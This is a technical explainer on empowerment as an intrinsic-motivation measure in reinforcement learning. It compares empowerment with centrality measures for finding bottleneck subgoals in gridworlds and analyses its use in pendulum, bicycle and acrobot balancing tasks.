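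The objection is stronger than they allowed, because empowerment was itself a local centrality measure in both 2008 experiments. *Analysis of Graphs for Digital Preservation Suitability* (2010) distinguishes local from global centrality by how many steps around a node each takes into account. The simplest local measure is degree centrality, the number of links a node has. In a deterministic world, one-step empowerment for an agent that may also stay put is log₂(degree + 1), and longer horizons extend the count to nodes further away. The advantage they claim for empowerment is in noisy environments, which they did not test.

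### Why closeness says little about bottlenecks

A state can be central without being a bottleneck, like the middle of an empty room. According to *A measure of centrality based on the network efficiency*, the network theorist Freeman associated closeness with independence and betweenness with control. By "control" he meant standing between others, which differs from the control over future states that empowerment measures.

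A node can have high empowerment and closeness without being a bottleneck. Suppose 100 outer nodes each link only to a single hub. Every path between two outer nodes then runs through the hub. The hub is one step from every other node, so it has the highest possible closeness, 1, and its one-step empowerment is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. If ten hubs replace it, each linked to all the other nodes, an agent can avoid any one hub by using another, so none is a bottleneck. Each hub still has a closeness of 1, and its one-step empowerment is slightly higher, at log₂ 110, or 6.78 bits.

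Anthony and colleagues chose closeness because it is the centrality measure that "most closely corresponds with the spirit of empowerment". That choice makes agreement between closeness and empowerment easier to obtain and less informative. They cite Şimşek and Barto's work on forming skills from betweenness, but only for its way of representing a world as a graph.

The box world could have been used to test whether empowerment identifies bottlenecks. The agent must enter one of the four cells next to the box before it can push it, so every path from the states with the box in its original place to the other states goes through those cells, which also have high empowerment. But the published comparison reports only closeness, and one movable object in an empty plane is not enough to tell whether empowerment would pick out a doorway.

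### Keeping only the most informative action sequences

A longer horizon removes the blindness but soon requires too much computation. *Impoverished Empowerment* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2009) proposed searching a few steps ahead, keeping a few of the sequences and searching again from where those end. The agent in the paper has four possible moves at each step, so it has 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, sequences of 15 steps. With three rounds of five steps and 16 sequences kept after each round, it examines only 33,792.

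In each round, the agent first calculates empowerment over all the short action sequences. It then applies the information bottleneck method, which compresses one variable while preserving as much information as possible about another. (The method is unrelated to bottleneck states.) Here it sorts the sequences into a fixed number of groups with similar outcomes, and the agent keeps the most representative sequence from each group.

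In one test, 64 three-step sequences led to 16 cells. An agent that could keep 16 sequences kept one for each cell, so it lost no empowerment. When it could keep only 12, it dropped the four cells that the most sequences reached. In another test, the agent kept 4 of 4,096 six-step sequences, and each of the four ended in a cell that no other sequence reached.

This preference for hard-to-reach cells arises because each end cell contributes equally to empowerment, and all the sequences that lead there share its contribution. On an open grid, only one six-step sequence ends six cells north of the start, whereas 400 return to it, so pruning favours the extremes and drops central cells. A nearby doorway may also be dropped as an end point because many sequences lead to it, although the surviving sequences may still pass through it.

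The paper reports promising initial results with doors and bridges but gives no details. Anthony's thesis adds that the kept sequences tend to end at bottlenecks between two areas, and that several can end close together. Random noise reduced this clustering because it made nearby end points easy to confuse. With a 5% chance that a random action would replace each intended one, the agent sent one sequence into each of four rooms.

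With pruning, the calculation selects desirable action sequences rather than measuring how desirable a state is, as the authors acknowledge. It can suggest places to go, but it does not produce an empowerment map that one could check against a task.

### Tree search and a bridge over lava

In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) kept the original quantity and looked for a way to find the next action that leads to the most empowered state with less computation. Earlier work had tried action sequences at random, which works badly in front of a narrow bridge because very few random sequences cross it.

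The method builds a tree of possible futures. Whenever a sequence reaches the horizon, the program adds the final state to the set kept at each node along the way. It then gives priority to branches that have produced many different states per visit, with a small bonus for branches it has rarely tried. When time runs out, the agent takes the action whose branch has the largest set.

Three additions were tested. The first rewards a branch for finding states that its sibling branches have not found. The second counts the states a sequence passes through as well as the one it ends in. The third tries every possible action at the final step. Counting intermediate states changes the quantity being measured, so the result is only a proxy for ordinary empowerment.

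They compared the variants with exhaustive search in 1,000 small random worlds made of earth, lava and empty space. At a horizon of four steps, exhaustive search needed 22,621 calls to the model of the world. With smaller budgets, the modified tree searches chose the best action more often than random sampling did, but their advantage shrank as the budget neared that of exhaustive search.

In a harder test, the agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger platform. Crossing the bridge required one specific sequence of four moves. With 12 actions and a horizon of ten steps, there were about 62 billion possible action sequences, and the program could make at most 10,000 model calls. Over 100 runs, the search with all three additions started towards the bridge 52% of the time, compared with 2% for random sampling and less than 5% for the plain tree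 search.

The agent heads for the bridge because it leads to the large platform, where the agent has room to move around and blocks to dig up. The bridge is a bottleneck with lava on both sides and little room to move, so a program that collected only the peaks of empowerment as subgoals could list the platform and leave out the bridge.

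## Doorways between rooms: when a bottleneck has high empowerment

The comparisons with closeness left open when empowerment picks out a doorway, but a small grid lets us work this out by hand. Two side-by-side rooms of 5 × 5 cells are joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle row, for a total of 51 cells. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and its moves never fail. Its n-step empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach within n steps.

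| Horizon | Cells reachable from the doorway | Empowerment | Cells reachable from a room's centre | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 9 | 3.17 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 3 steps | 19 | 4.25 bits | 22 | 4.46 bits |
| 4 steps | 29 | 4.86 bits | 27 | 4.75 bits |
| 5 steps | 39 | 5.29 bits | 30 | 4.91 bits |
| 7 steps | 51 | 5.67 bits | 40 | 5.32 bits |
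| 10 steps | 51 | 5.67 bits | 51 | 5.67 bits |

As in the earlier example with smaller rooms, the walls beside the doorway at first limit how many cells the agent can reach from it. From the centre of a room, the agent can reach most of that room within three steps, but then it has to go through the doorway to reach new cells. At four steps, the number of cells reachable from the doorway overtakes the number reachable from the centre. The gap is largest at six steps, when the agent can reach 47 cells from the doorway and 35 from the centre. From 14 steps on, the agent can reach all 51 cells from anywhere, so the empowerment map is flat.

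The horizon at which the doorway's empowerment exceeds that of a room's centre depends on the building. With 3 × 3 rooms, it was three steps. With 7 × 7 rooms, the two are equal at five steps, when each can reach 47 cells, and the doorway's is higher from six. Moving the doorway of the 5 × 5 rooms from the middle of the wall to its end raises the horizon from four steps to five. A building with both small and large rooms may therefore have no single horizon that suits all its doorways.

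The thickness of the wall also matters. Suppose the wall runs between cells instead of occupying a column, so that the opening is a missing piece of wall between two cells. From either of those cells, the agent can reach 5, 13 and 23 cells in one, two and three steps, compared with 5, 13 and 22 from the centre of a room. The agent can now reach at least as many cells from the opening as from the centre at each of these horizons. With the thicker wall, the doorway scored low at short horizons because of the walls beside it, not because of its position between the rooms.

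### Empowerment as a radius

Counting cells works only without noise. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues looked for a definition of centrality that also covers noisy dynamics and continuous states. They began with P(s₀), the set of all state occupancies that a policy can produce from a starting state s₀. With finitely many states, this set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

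They measured distance in this set by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)], which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also uses to score how distinctive an action sequence is. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p assigns more probability to states that are rare under q. Unlike an ordinary distance, it usually changes when p and q are swapped.

Their Theorem 4.1 equates the potential empowerment of s₀ with a radius:

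E(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q).

This radius is the largest distance between a reference distribution q and any reachable occupancy, with q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. A "ball" of this radius centered at q is the smallest that covers everything the agent can bring about.

Suppose an agent at a junction must go left or right on its first step and can never leave the room it enters. With γ = 0.5, half of all runs stop at the junction before the agent has moved. The skill "go left" ends at the junction with probability ½ and in the left room with probability ½, and "go right" does the same with the right room. The best reference gives the junction ½ and each room ¼, because moving it closer to one skill would move it further from the other. Each skill's distance from this reference is ½ × log₂ 1 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, so the junction has an empowerment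 of 0.5 bits.

Ji and her co-authors proved that this pattern holds in general. The best reference is the average occupancy of an optimal set of skills, and every skill in use lies at the full radius from that reference, at a corner of the polytope. A skill that went left three times in four would lie between the corners, so the agent would not use it.

A skill can affect the future only through its occupancy, so choosing a set of skills and how often to use each one amounts to choosing a probability distribution over P(s₀). The result then follows from the standard theorem that the capacity of any channel equals the smallest worst-case divergence of its outputs from a single reference distribution.

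This makes precise the link between empowerment and centrality that Anthony and colleagues had observed in graphs, and it does not rely on shortest paths. A state is central in this sense if the agent can choose between a wide set of futures from there, wherever the state lies on the floor plan. Every state's set of futures has a radius, and the theorem does not predict which states have the largest. A doorway has a large radius if the agent can get well into both rooms before the run ends, which again depends on the horizon.

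### The time saved by committing to a skill

Bottlenecks enter with Lemma 4.2, which Ji and colleagues titled "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". It rewrites empowerment as a saving of time. Suppose the agent wants to end a run in some state s₊ and keeps making fresh attempts from s₀ until it succeeds. It can draw a new skill at random before each attempt, or commit to one skill z and use it every time. Let H be the number of attempts it needs. Then

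E(s₀) = max over π of the average of [log E[H(s₀ → s₊)] − log E[H(s₀ → s₊ | z)]],

where the average runs over the skills z and the states s₊ in which they end.

At the junction, an agent that draws its skill at random ends up in the left room on one attempt in four, so it needs four attempts on average. An agent committed to "go left" needs two. Commitment saves log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit in this case, and nothing on runs that stop at the junction itself. Each case accounts for half of the runs, so the average saving is 0.5 bits, the same as the radius.

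The agreement is exact because the average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success. The difference between the two logarithms is therefore log [p(s₊ | s₀, z) / p(s₊ | s₀)], whose average is by definition the mutual information between the skill and the final state. The "time" is the number of attempts, each starting from s₀, not the number of steps.

For the same reason, the lemma alone cannot prove the claim in its title. The proof assumes nothing about bottlenecks, and Ji et al. note in it that the identity holds for any policy. The identity also holds in every state. For example, in a dead end where the agent's actions make no difference, commitment saves no time and empowerment is zero, so the two sides are still equal.

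The claim about bottlenecks rests on the interpretation that an agent at a bottleneck has to commit to different skills to get quickly to the regions on either side. This describes a doorway between two large rooms well, but it also fits the middle of an empty room, where the agent has to commit to one of four corners. Some bottlenecks also offer little choice. In a long corridor one cell wide, every inner cell separates the two ends, yet the agent can reach at most 11 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 3.46 bits, compared with 61 cells and 5.93 bits on an open grid.

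In another version, the agent does not return to s₀ when a skill ends, but draws another skill and continues from where it is. Empowerment then measures how much the first skill shortens the "temporal distance" to later states, a measure of travel time that remains meaningful in continuous spaces. This comes closer to the everyday idea of a doorway saving time, because the agent makes one continuous journey. However, this quantity differs from the original empowerment because the first skill now has to influence states that the agent reaches after it has moved on to other skills.

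### Two openings and a key

The direct evidence about doorways comes from small grids. Ji and colleagues first computed potential empowerment in an open 5 × 5 grid, where it was highest in the centre. They then computed the empowerment of each cell in two 8 × 8 grids divided by a wall, using two discount factors. One grid had an opening in the middle of the wall, and the other had an opening in the corner.

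With γ = 0.95, an average look-ahead of twenty steps, empowerment was high at the opening in both grids. With γ = 0.5, an average of two steps, it was high at the central opening, but in the grid with the corner opening it was high in the middle of each room. The corner result matches the count for 5 × 5 rooms, in which a doorway at the end of the wall needs a longer horizon to stand out. The central result at γ = 0.5 does not match the count for a doorway cell with walls on two sides, but it would fit an opening in a thin wall, where the count is as high as at the centre of a room even with a one-step horizon.

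These maps are estimates. A set of occupancies can have as many corners as there are ways to assign an action to every state, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the open 5 × 5 grid with five actions. For that grid, the search used 500 random rewards for each starting state and solved for the policy that collected the most of each reward, because such a policy always lies at a corner. An optimiser was then run over the resulting skills. The grids with openings used the same search. Since it can miss corners, it gives a lower bound on empowerment, and small differences between neighbouring cells may come from the sampling. The version with one continuous journey produced very similar maps, with high values at both openings.

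The paper shows the comparison as coloured maps and does not report how far the opening's empowerment exceeds that of the cells around it. Two layouts are also limited evidence for a general claim about bottlenecks. In both, the opening leads to a large area on either side, which is the most favourable case.

The gridworld with a key, discussed earlier with the taxi, illustrates the radius better than it does bottlenecks. The centre of the grid lies halfway between the starting point and the key, so the agent crosses it on the way to the key and later returns there to stay. The agent has more possible futures from that square once it holds the key.

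The bottleneck here is the square where the agent picks up the key, but the agent doesn't stay there because it can do more from the centre. If we marked only the point of highest empowerment, we would record "stand in the centre with the key" and miss "fetch the key".

### Subgoals from betweenness

Betweenness measures bottlenecks directly, so it is the natural alternative to empowerment for finding them. In *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, Şimşek and Barto (2008) computed the betweenness of every state, used the local maxima (states that scored at least as high as all their immediate neighbours) as subgoals, and gave the agent a skill for reaching each one.

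On the two 5 × 5 rooms, this rule picks the two cells on either side of the doorway, which are the local maxima, instead of the doorway itself, though a difference of one cell hardly matters for a skill. The doorway lies on every path between the 25 cells of one room and the 25 of the other, for a score of 625 pairs. The cell just inside a room lies on every path from the other 24 cells of that room to the doorway and the 25 cells beyond it, which gives 624 pairs. It also lies on some of the shortest paths within its own room, which add about 22, for a total of about 646. The centre of a room scores about 237. Şimşek and Barto found the same pattern in their two-room grid, where the two cells beside the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway.

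This calculation has no horizon, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right one. But unlike empowerment, it needs the whole graph, and its running time grows with the number of nodes times the number of edges. For the box world of 419,121 states, that is about 700 billion operations. At least when all edges have equal weight, the calculation also treats a transition that succeeds one time in a hundred like one that always succeeds, whereas empowerment accounts for the difference.

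Şimşek and Barto also wanted to avoid building the full graph. They had an agent take 40,000 random steps, built a small graph from every 1,000 transitions, and looked for local maxima of betweenness in each. A state became a subgoal if it had appeared in at least ten of these graphs and was a local maximum in at least a fifth of them. They offered this as a proof of concept, and it shows that betweenness can also be estimated from local samples, which weakens the argument that only empowerment is local.

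Another of their grids has an extra action that connects two distant cells, and those two cells are the local maxima of betweenness. Empowerment should find them easily. On an open grid, an agent at one end of such a shortcut can reach the usual 61 cells in five steps, plus 41 more around the far end, so its empowerment is 6.67 bits instead of 5.93. Because the shortcut adds an exit without adding walls, its ends stand out even with a horizon of one step.

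The taxi task allows a closer comparison because Şimşek and Barto used nearly the same version as Jung and colleagues. Betweenness had its highest local maxima at the deliveries. It had other local maxima at the passenger's location, at the destination with the passenger on board, and at two squares in the middle of the grid that restrict driving. When the passenger was waiting at Y, the maximum was a few squares away from Y. Otherwise, the pick-up point was a local peak of betweenness, though it was not a local peak of empowerment in the simplified count of the taxi's reachable states.

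Unlike Jung and his co-authors, Şimşek and Barto also tested whether the subgoals helped an agent learn. They compared three agents: one with only single-step actions, one that also had skills for reaching the betweenness subgoals, and one that had the same number of skills for reaching randomly chosen states. In the two-room grid, each agent faced 100 tasks with random goals. The betweenness skills greatly reduced the number of steps the agent needed, but the random skills helped much less. In the taxi task, the agent with betweenness skills also learned faster than the other two.

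Şimşek and Barto (2007) found in *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills* that random subgoals improved learning remarkably in a grid of four rooms, though less than the subgoals their own method chose. Any skill that carries an agent across a large grid can save it time. A future test would therefore need to show that subgoals chosen by empowerment beat random ones, not just single-step actions.

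*Discovering Temporal Structure* treats doorways as a typical success for betweenness, but *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that betweenness gives no clear way to arrange skills in several levels, even in Towers of Hanoi, where larger and smaller peaks in betweenness are easy to tell apart. The 2023 paper instead divides the graph into clusters and builds skills for moving between them. In Towers of Hanoi, all these skills pass through local maxima of betweenness.

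### An empowered agent in four rooms

A doorway can have high empowerment without an agent ever using it. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues placed an agent in four rooms of 5 × 5 cells. Each room has openings to two others and food in the corner furthest from the openings. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put. It loses one unit of energy per step, regains energy at the food, and dies if it runs out. The 104 locations and 101 energy levels give 10,504 states.

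The agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy. At every step it computed the 5-step empowerment of each state it could reach next, and moved to the one with the highest value. The researchers chose five steps so that the agent could look into the neighbouring rooms. But the agent went back and forth between the middle of the room and the food, and visited only a small part of the building.

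They explain that the agent prefers places from which it can reach many states, such as the middle of a room, and that it goes to the food when its energy is low. But if only the agent's position counted, empowerment would be higher in the doorways. The agent can reach 55 cells in five steps from a doorway and 39 from the centre of a room, assuming it can't cut corners diagonally.

Including the agent's energy level in its state reverses this order, because being in the same cell after one meal or after two counts as two outcomes. The food is two moves from the centre, so an agent starting there can spend one, two or three of its remaining steps eating and any others moving. This adds 29 combinations of cell and energy level, bringing the total to 68. An agent starting from an opening needs all five steps to reach the food, so it has no time to eat and the total remains 55. These totals assume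 that the agent has enough energy for all five steps and is not already full.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether empowerment detects doorways when the agent observes only its position. It does show that empowerment depends heavily on what the agent observes, since adding one variable, the energy level, was enough to move the high values away from the openings. Ramírez-Ruiz and his co-authors wanted to compare how varied different agents' behaviour was, not to find subgoals. Their own agent, which maximises the variety of its future actions, visited all four rooms.

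### Reading subgoals off a map

An empowerment map gives every state a number, but picking subgoals from it still requires a rule for which numbers are high enough. The obvious rule is to take the local peaks. The next table gives the number of cells reachable from each cell in the middle row of the left-hand 5 × 5 room, ordered from the far wall to the doorway.

| Horizon | Far wall | Second cell | Centre | Fourth cell | Beside the doorway | Doorway |
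|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14 | 19 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 steps | 19 | 24 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| 5 steps | 24 | 27 | 30 | 35 | 38 | 39 |
| 8 steps | 35 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 51 | 51 |

At a horizon of three steps, empowerment peaks in the centre of each room. At four steps, and again at eight, the doorway ties with the cells on either side of it. The rule picks out the doorway alone only at five, six and seven steps, where it is the only peak.

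A rule for selecting states must also specify how to treat ties. Şimşek and Barto accepted a state that tied with its neighbours. Applied to empowerment at three steps, their rule would accept the doorway, which ties with the cells beside it, even though the centres of the rooms score higher. At 14 steps or more, it would accept all 51 cells.

A stricter rule would require a peak to exceed its neighbours by some margin. This would remove accidental peaks from a noisy estimate, but it could easily remove the doorway as well. At five steps, the doorway is 0.38 bits above the centre of a room but only 0.04 bits above the cells next to it, and the gap to those cells never exceeds about 0.06 bits. An estimate with errors of a tenth of a bit could therefore put the peak a cell or two away. Comparing each state with others several steps away would be safer than comparing it with its immediate neighbours.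 Subtracting the average of the whole map, as Jung and colleagues did before plotting the taxi grid, makes the differences easier to see but does not move the peaks.

When neighbouring states have similar scores, a rule that accepts everything above a threshold can select too many of them. In 2007, Şimşek and Barto's first selection produced groups of adjacent subgoals. The extra skills gave the agent more to learn without helping it, so they kept only the best-supported state in each connected group. Subgoals chosen by empowerment would need similar filtering where a broad area of neighbouring states has high empowerment.

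### Places to stay and places to pass through

Even a perfect method for finding empowerment peaks would only identify where an agent should wait if it doesn't yet know what it will have to do. In the two 5 × 5 rooms with a horizon of five steps, that place is the doorway, from which the agent can reach any cell in either room within seven steps. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment would walk to the doorway and stop there. With a horizon of three steps, it would stop in the centre of the room where it started and never reach the other room.

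A subgoal only has to help the agent get somewhere else, so it doesn't need high empowerment. With the right horizon, the doorway has high empowerment and is also a useful subgoal, whereas the square with the key and the narrow bridge over lava are useful only as steps toward other states.

Where an agent stops also depends on how it adds up empowerment over time. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) describes a gridworld agent that maximizes the discounted sum of one-step empowerment along its path. The values were high where the agent could reach many states and low near corners and dead ends. In the two rooms, the doorway's one-step score is 1.58 bits, the same as a corner's, so an agent with this objective has reason to cross the doorway but not to stay there. In the grid with the key, Ji and colleagues summed long-range empowerment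 instead.

A set of skills can still be useful if it has no subgoal at the doorway. The three-step map would give a designer two subgoals, one in the centre of each room, and a skill for reaching the centre of the other room has to take the agent through the doorway. The clusters in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* work in much the same way. However, the skill is longer and may be harder to learn, because an agent exploring at random has to find the doorway before it can receive any reward. A subgoal at the doorway would split the journey at the point where a random walk is most likely to fail.

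## Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot: salient states in continuous control

In a gridworld without noise, computing empowerment means counting the cells an agent can reach. This doesn't work for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity that both vary continuously. A slightly stronger push always leads to a slightly different state, so the reachable states can't be counted. Jung and colleagues extended empowerment to such systems and tested it on three balancing problems: a pendulum, a bicycle and a two-link robot called the acrobot. Without any reward, the agent reached the upright position in each and stayed there.

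### Why continuous states need noise

If an agent could set a sensor reading to any number with perfect precision, it could encode unlimited information in the number's digits, and the channel's capacity would be infinite. Salge and colleagues note that noise keeps capacity finite in the real world, but that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level. If the agent has only finitely many actions, each action sequence usually leads to a different final state. Every state then has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of sequences, so empowerment can't be used to pick out salient states.

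Dividing the range of values into bins makes counting possible again, but it can make states look salient when they are not. In an example from the same review, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach positions that round to 1 or to 2, while from 1.0 both neighbouring positions round to 1. The agent appears more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

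Jung and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise, a random error that follows a bell curve, to the final state. The noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. If there are two actions and their outcomes lie one standard deviation apart, the capacity is 0.16 bits, rising to 0.49 bits at two standard deviations and 0.91 bits at four.

With too little noise, almost all outcomes count as distinct and the empowerment map is flat at its maximum. With too much, outcomes become hard to distinguish and the map is flat near zero. The right amount also depends on the horizon, because a longer horizon spreads the outcomes further apart. These settings were found by trial and error for each task, with no theory for choosing them.

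### Sampling outcomes and learning the dynamics

The calculation still uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, but the sum over final states becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Jung and colleagues estimated it by the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an integral with an average over random samples. For each action sequence a, they drew M final states x′₁, …, x′_M and computed its distinctiveness as

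d(a) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ ln [p(x′ⱼ | x, a) / Σᵢ p(aᵢ) p(x′ⱼ | x, aᵢ)].

With the 200 samples per sequence that they used, 125 sequences require about 3.1 million probability densities for each state.

When the dynamics were unknown, the agent learned them with Gaussian processes, a regression method that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance is larger where there are few examples nearby. Each combination of action and state variable had its own Gaussian process, which made ten for the pendulum. To predict several steps ahead, the agent fed the mean of each prediction into the next one. This ignores the accumulated uncertainty, but the error was judged negligible over such short horizons.

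### Three balancing tasks

In the main experiments, the agent knew the dynamics. It chose greedily, always moving to the next state with the highest empowerment.

| Task | State variables | Actions | Horizon | Action sequences | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle and angular velocity | 5 | 3 steps | 125 | 0.01 |
| Bicycle | Roll and handlebar angles and their velocities | 5 | 3 steps, each held for 4 simulation steps | 125 | 0.001 |
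| Acrobot | Two joint angles and their velocities | 3 | 5 steps, each held for 4 simulation steps | 243 | 0.01 |

The pendulum's motor can exert at most 5 newton-metres of torque, while gravity exerts up to 9.81, so the agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. It did so and then kept the pendulum upright, although it looked only 0.6 seconds ahead. Jung and colleagues found that it behaved almost identically to dynamic programming, which used an explicit goal to compute the best action in every state.

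The bicycle moves at 10 km/h and counts as fallen once it leans more than 12° to either side. The agent was tested from 143 starting combinations of lean and roll rate, and it kept the bicycle going for 20 seconds from a wide range of them. Many of the falls were physically unavoidable. In one case the bicycle fell from a starting position but stayed up from its mirror image, because of a sampling error that disappeared with more samples.

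After a fall, no action has any effect, so empowerment is zero. A rider does have little control over a bicycle lying on the ground, but the sharp boundary at 12° comes from the task definition. Although the agent received no reward, the dynamics it was given already included a rule for what counts as failure.

The acrobot resembles a gymnast hanging from a high bar who can bend only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and balanced it there. Empowerment increased over the run, though not at every step, and peaked in the handstand.

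### The acrobot's ready-made balancing action

Full torque in either direction is enough to swing the acrobot up but not to balance it, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a feedback controller they computed from the dynamics around the handstand. This controller works only very close to the handstand and can't swing the acrobot up.

The extra controller action may be part of the reason empowerment peaks at the handstand. Further from it, the controller's output hits the motor's limit, so the action duplicates one of the other two. The agent then has at most 2⁵ = 32 distinct action sequences, or 5 bits of empowerment, compared with up to 3⁵ = 243, or 7.92 bits, near the handstand. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the handstand would have been a peak without the extra action.

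*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* provides better evidence. It computes empowerment for a similar double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint and no ready-made balancing action. Empowerment was highest with both links upright, and an agent that followed the empowerment gradient reached that position and balanced there. The same method balanced a single pendulum and a pole on a moving cart.

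### Exploring without a model

In another experiment, the pendulum agent started without a model of the dynamics. Each episode lasted 500 steps and began with the pendulum hanging down. The agent updated its model every ten steps. When the model was uncertain about an action, the agent raised that action's score towards ln 125, the highest possible empowerment, which made the agent more likely to try it.

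Jung and colleagues compared this agent with RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that assigns high value to unvisited states. RMAX received a penalty for every step spent away from the upright position.

| Agent | Episodes until steady behaviour |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3 |
| RMAX, grid of size 25 | 23 |
| RMAX, grid of size 50 | 60 |
| RMAX, grid of size 75 | 117 |
| RMAX, grid of size 100 | 165 |

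The empowerment agent performed somewhat worse in the end. The paper gives the final costs as "about 56 versus 78" but doesn't make clear which agent each belongs to. Since each step away from the goal adds a cost of 1, 78 is presumably the empowerment agent's cost.

The difference in speed is partly due to how the two agents modelled the environment. The Gaussian processes could generalise from a few examples, whereas RMAX used a grid and had to try nearly every action in every cell. According to the paper, a Gaussian process could not have learned the penalty, because the penalty is the same almost everywhere and the model would have predicted that there was no goal. RMAX could also have found a goal at any other angle, but the empowerment agent could only go where empowerment was high.

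### A goal at an oblique angle

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment goes to the wrong place if the task is to hold the pendulum at an oblique angle. The motor can hold the pendulum still at up to about 31° from the vertical, so such a task is possible.

They reply that an oblique target seems unnatural unless the task specifies it, and that balancing upright is the most unbiased task for a pendulum. For goals that are arbitrary, such as a random cell in a maze, they use the goalkeeper's argument for waiting where empowerment is high. They also acknowledge that all three of their tasks are survival tasks, in which the agent must avoid states where it can no longer do anything.

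The reply is a weak defence of empowerment as a guide to tasks. A robot arm often has to hold an oblique angle, and its dynamics don't indicate which angle its user wants. If "natural" means "favoured by the dynamics", the reply is circular. The reply works better as advice on where to wait, because a pendulum balanced upright can quickly fall to either side.

The results also provide little evidence about subgoals, because the upright position is the goal itself. They do support the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, at least for tasks where the aim is to remain in control.

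### A formula for small actions

Sampling becomes too expensive as the number of action sequences grows. If the actions are small, however, their effects simply add up, and there is no need to list the sequences. Let A be the list of actions and O the final observation, measured as a deviation from where the system would have ended up by itself. Then

O = G A + noise.

Each entry of the matrix G is the effect of one action on one part of the final observation, and G depends on the starting state. Every part of the observation has Gaussian noise with variance σ². The variances of the actions can add up to at most P, called the power, because capacity would be infinite without a limit. The capacity follows in four steps.

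1. Mutual information is the entropy of O minus the entropy of the noise. Among all distributions with the same variances and covariances, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the best choice of A is Gaussian.
2. Multiplying by G amounts to rotating the actions, stretching them by factors s₁, s₂, … and rotating the result. These factors are the singular values of G. The rotations change neither the noise nor the total power, so the channel splits into independent channels, one for each singular value.
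3. A channel with stretch sᵢ and power pᵢ carries ½ log₂(1 + sᵢ²pᵢ/σ²) bits.
4. At the best allocation, moving a little power from one channel to another gains nothing. Setting the derivatives equal shows that pᵢ + σ²/sᵢ² must have the same value μ in every channel that receives power.

The result is

E(s) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + sᵢ²pᵢ/σ²), with pᵢ = max(μ − σ²/sᵢ², 0),

where μ is chosen so that the powers add up to P. Engineers call this "water-filling", because the power spreads like water poured into connected vessels with floors at heights σ²/sᵢ². A vessel whose floor is above the water level μ stays dry.

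In this example, an agent controls a frictionless pendulum one metre long. It can change the pendulum's angular velocity with small kicks at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and it observes the angle and angular velocity at 0.6 seconds. The table gives the effect of a kick of one radian per second, calculated from the linearised equations of motion.

| Starting position and observation | Kick at 0 s | Kick at 0.2 s | Kick at 0.4 s |
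|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, effect on angle | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Upright, effect on velocity | 3.35 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Hanging, effect on angle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Hanging, effect on velocity | −0.30 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The singular values are 4.19 and 0.14 for the upright pendulum and 0.94 and 0.43 for the hanging one. Let P = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01. For the upright pendulum, the floors are at 0.0006 and 0.50, so all the power goes to the stronger channel and empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 4.19² × 10) = 3.73 bits. For the hanging pendulum, the floors are at 0.011 and 0.054 and the water level is 0.083. The channels receive powers of 0.072 and 0.028 and carry 1.44 and 0.30 bits, so empowerment is 1.74 bits.

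The upright position is ahead by two bits, which means about four times as many distinguishable outcomes. The reason is gravity, which amplifies a small push at the top and counteracts it at the bottom. The lead depends on the noise:

| P/σ² | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 10 | 3.73 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 10,000 | 11.55 bits | 10.98 bits |

Empowerment also depends on where the noise enters. If the observation is exact and the only noise is random kicks added to the agent's own, gravity amplifies the noise as much as the signal, and empowerment at P/σ² = 10 is 2.58 bits in both positions. The upright position stands out only if some of the noise does not grow along with the effects of the actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* therefore treats noise in the final observation as essential for comparing states.

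The same paper relates empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly nearby trajectories of a system move apart. In this approximation, a salient state is one where the future is especially sensitive to the agent's actions. The formula also works with very fine time steps, such as the paper's half-second horizon divided into one-millisecond steps, which would be far too many for listing every action sequence. With torque limited to 1 newton-metre, the agent took about 13 seconds to swing a pendulum up and then needed only tiny corrections.

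### Learning the channel from data

Before this work, *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) had replaced the sampling in Jung and colleagues' method with calculations on Gaussian distributions. The divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula, and a technique called variance propagation estimates how the spread of the actions affects the spread of the next state. This allowed continuous actions instead of a short list. The method was tested only on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, where empowerment peaked with the pendulum upright and at rest.

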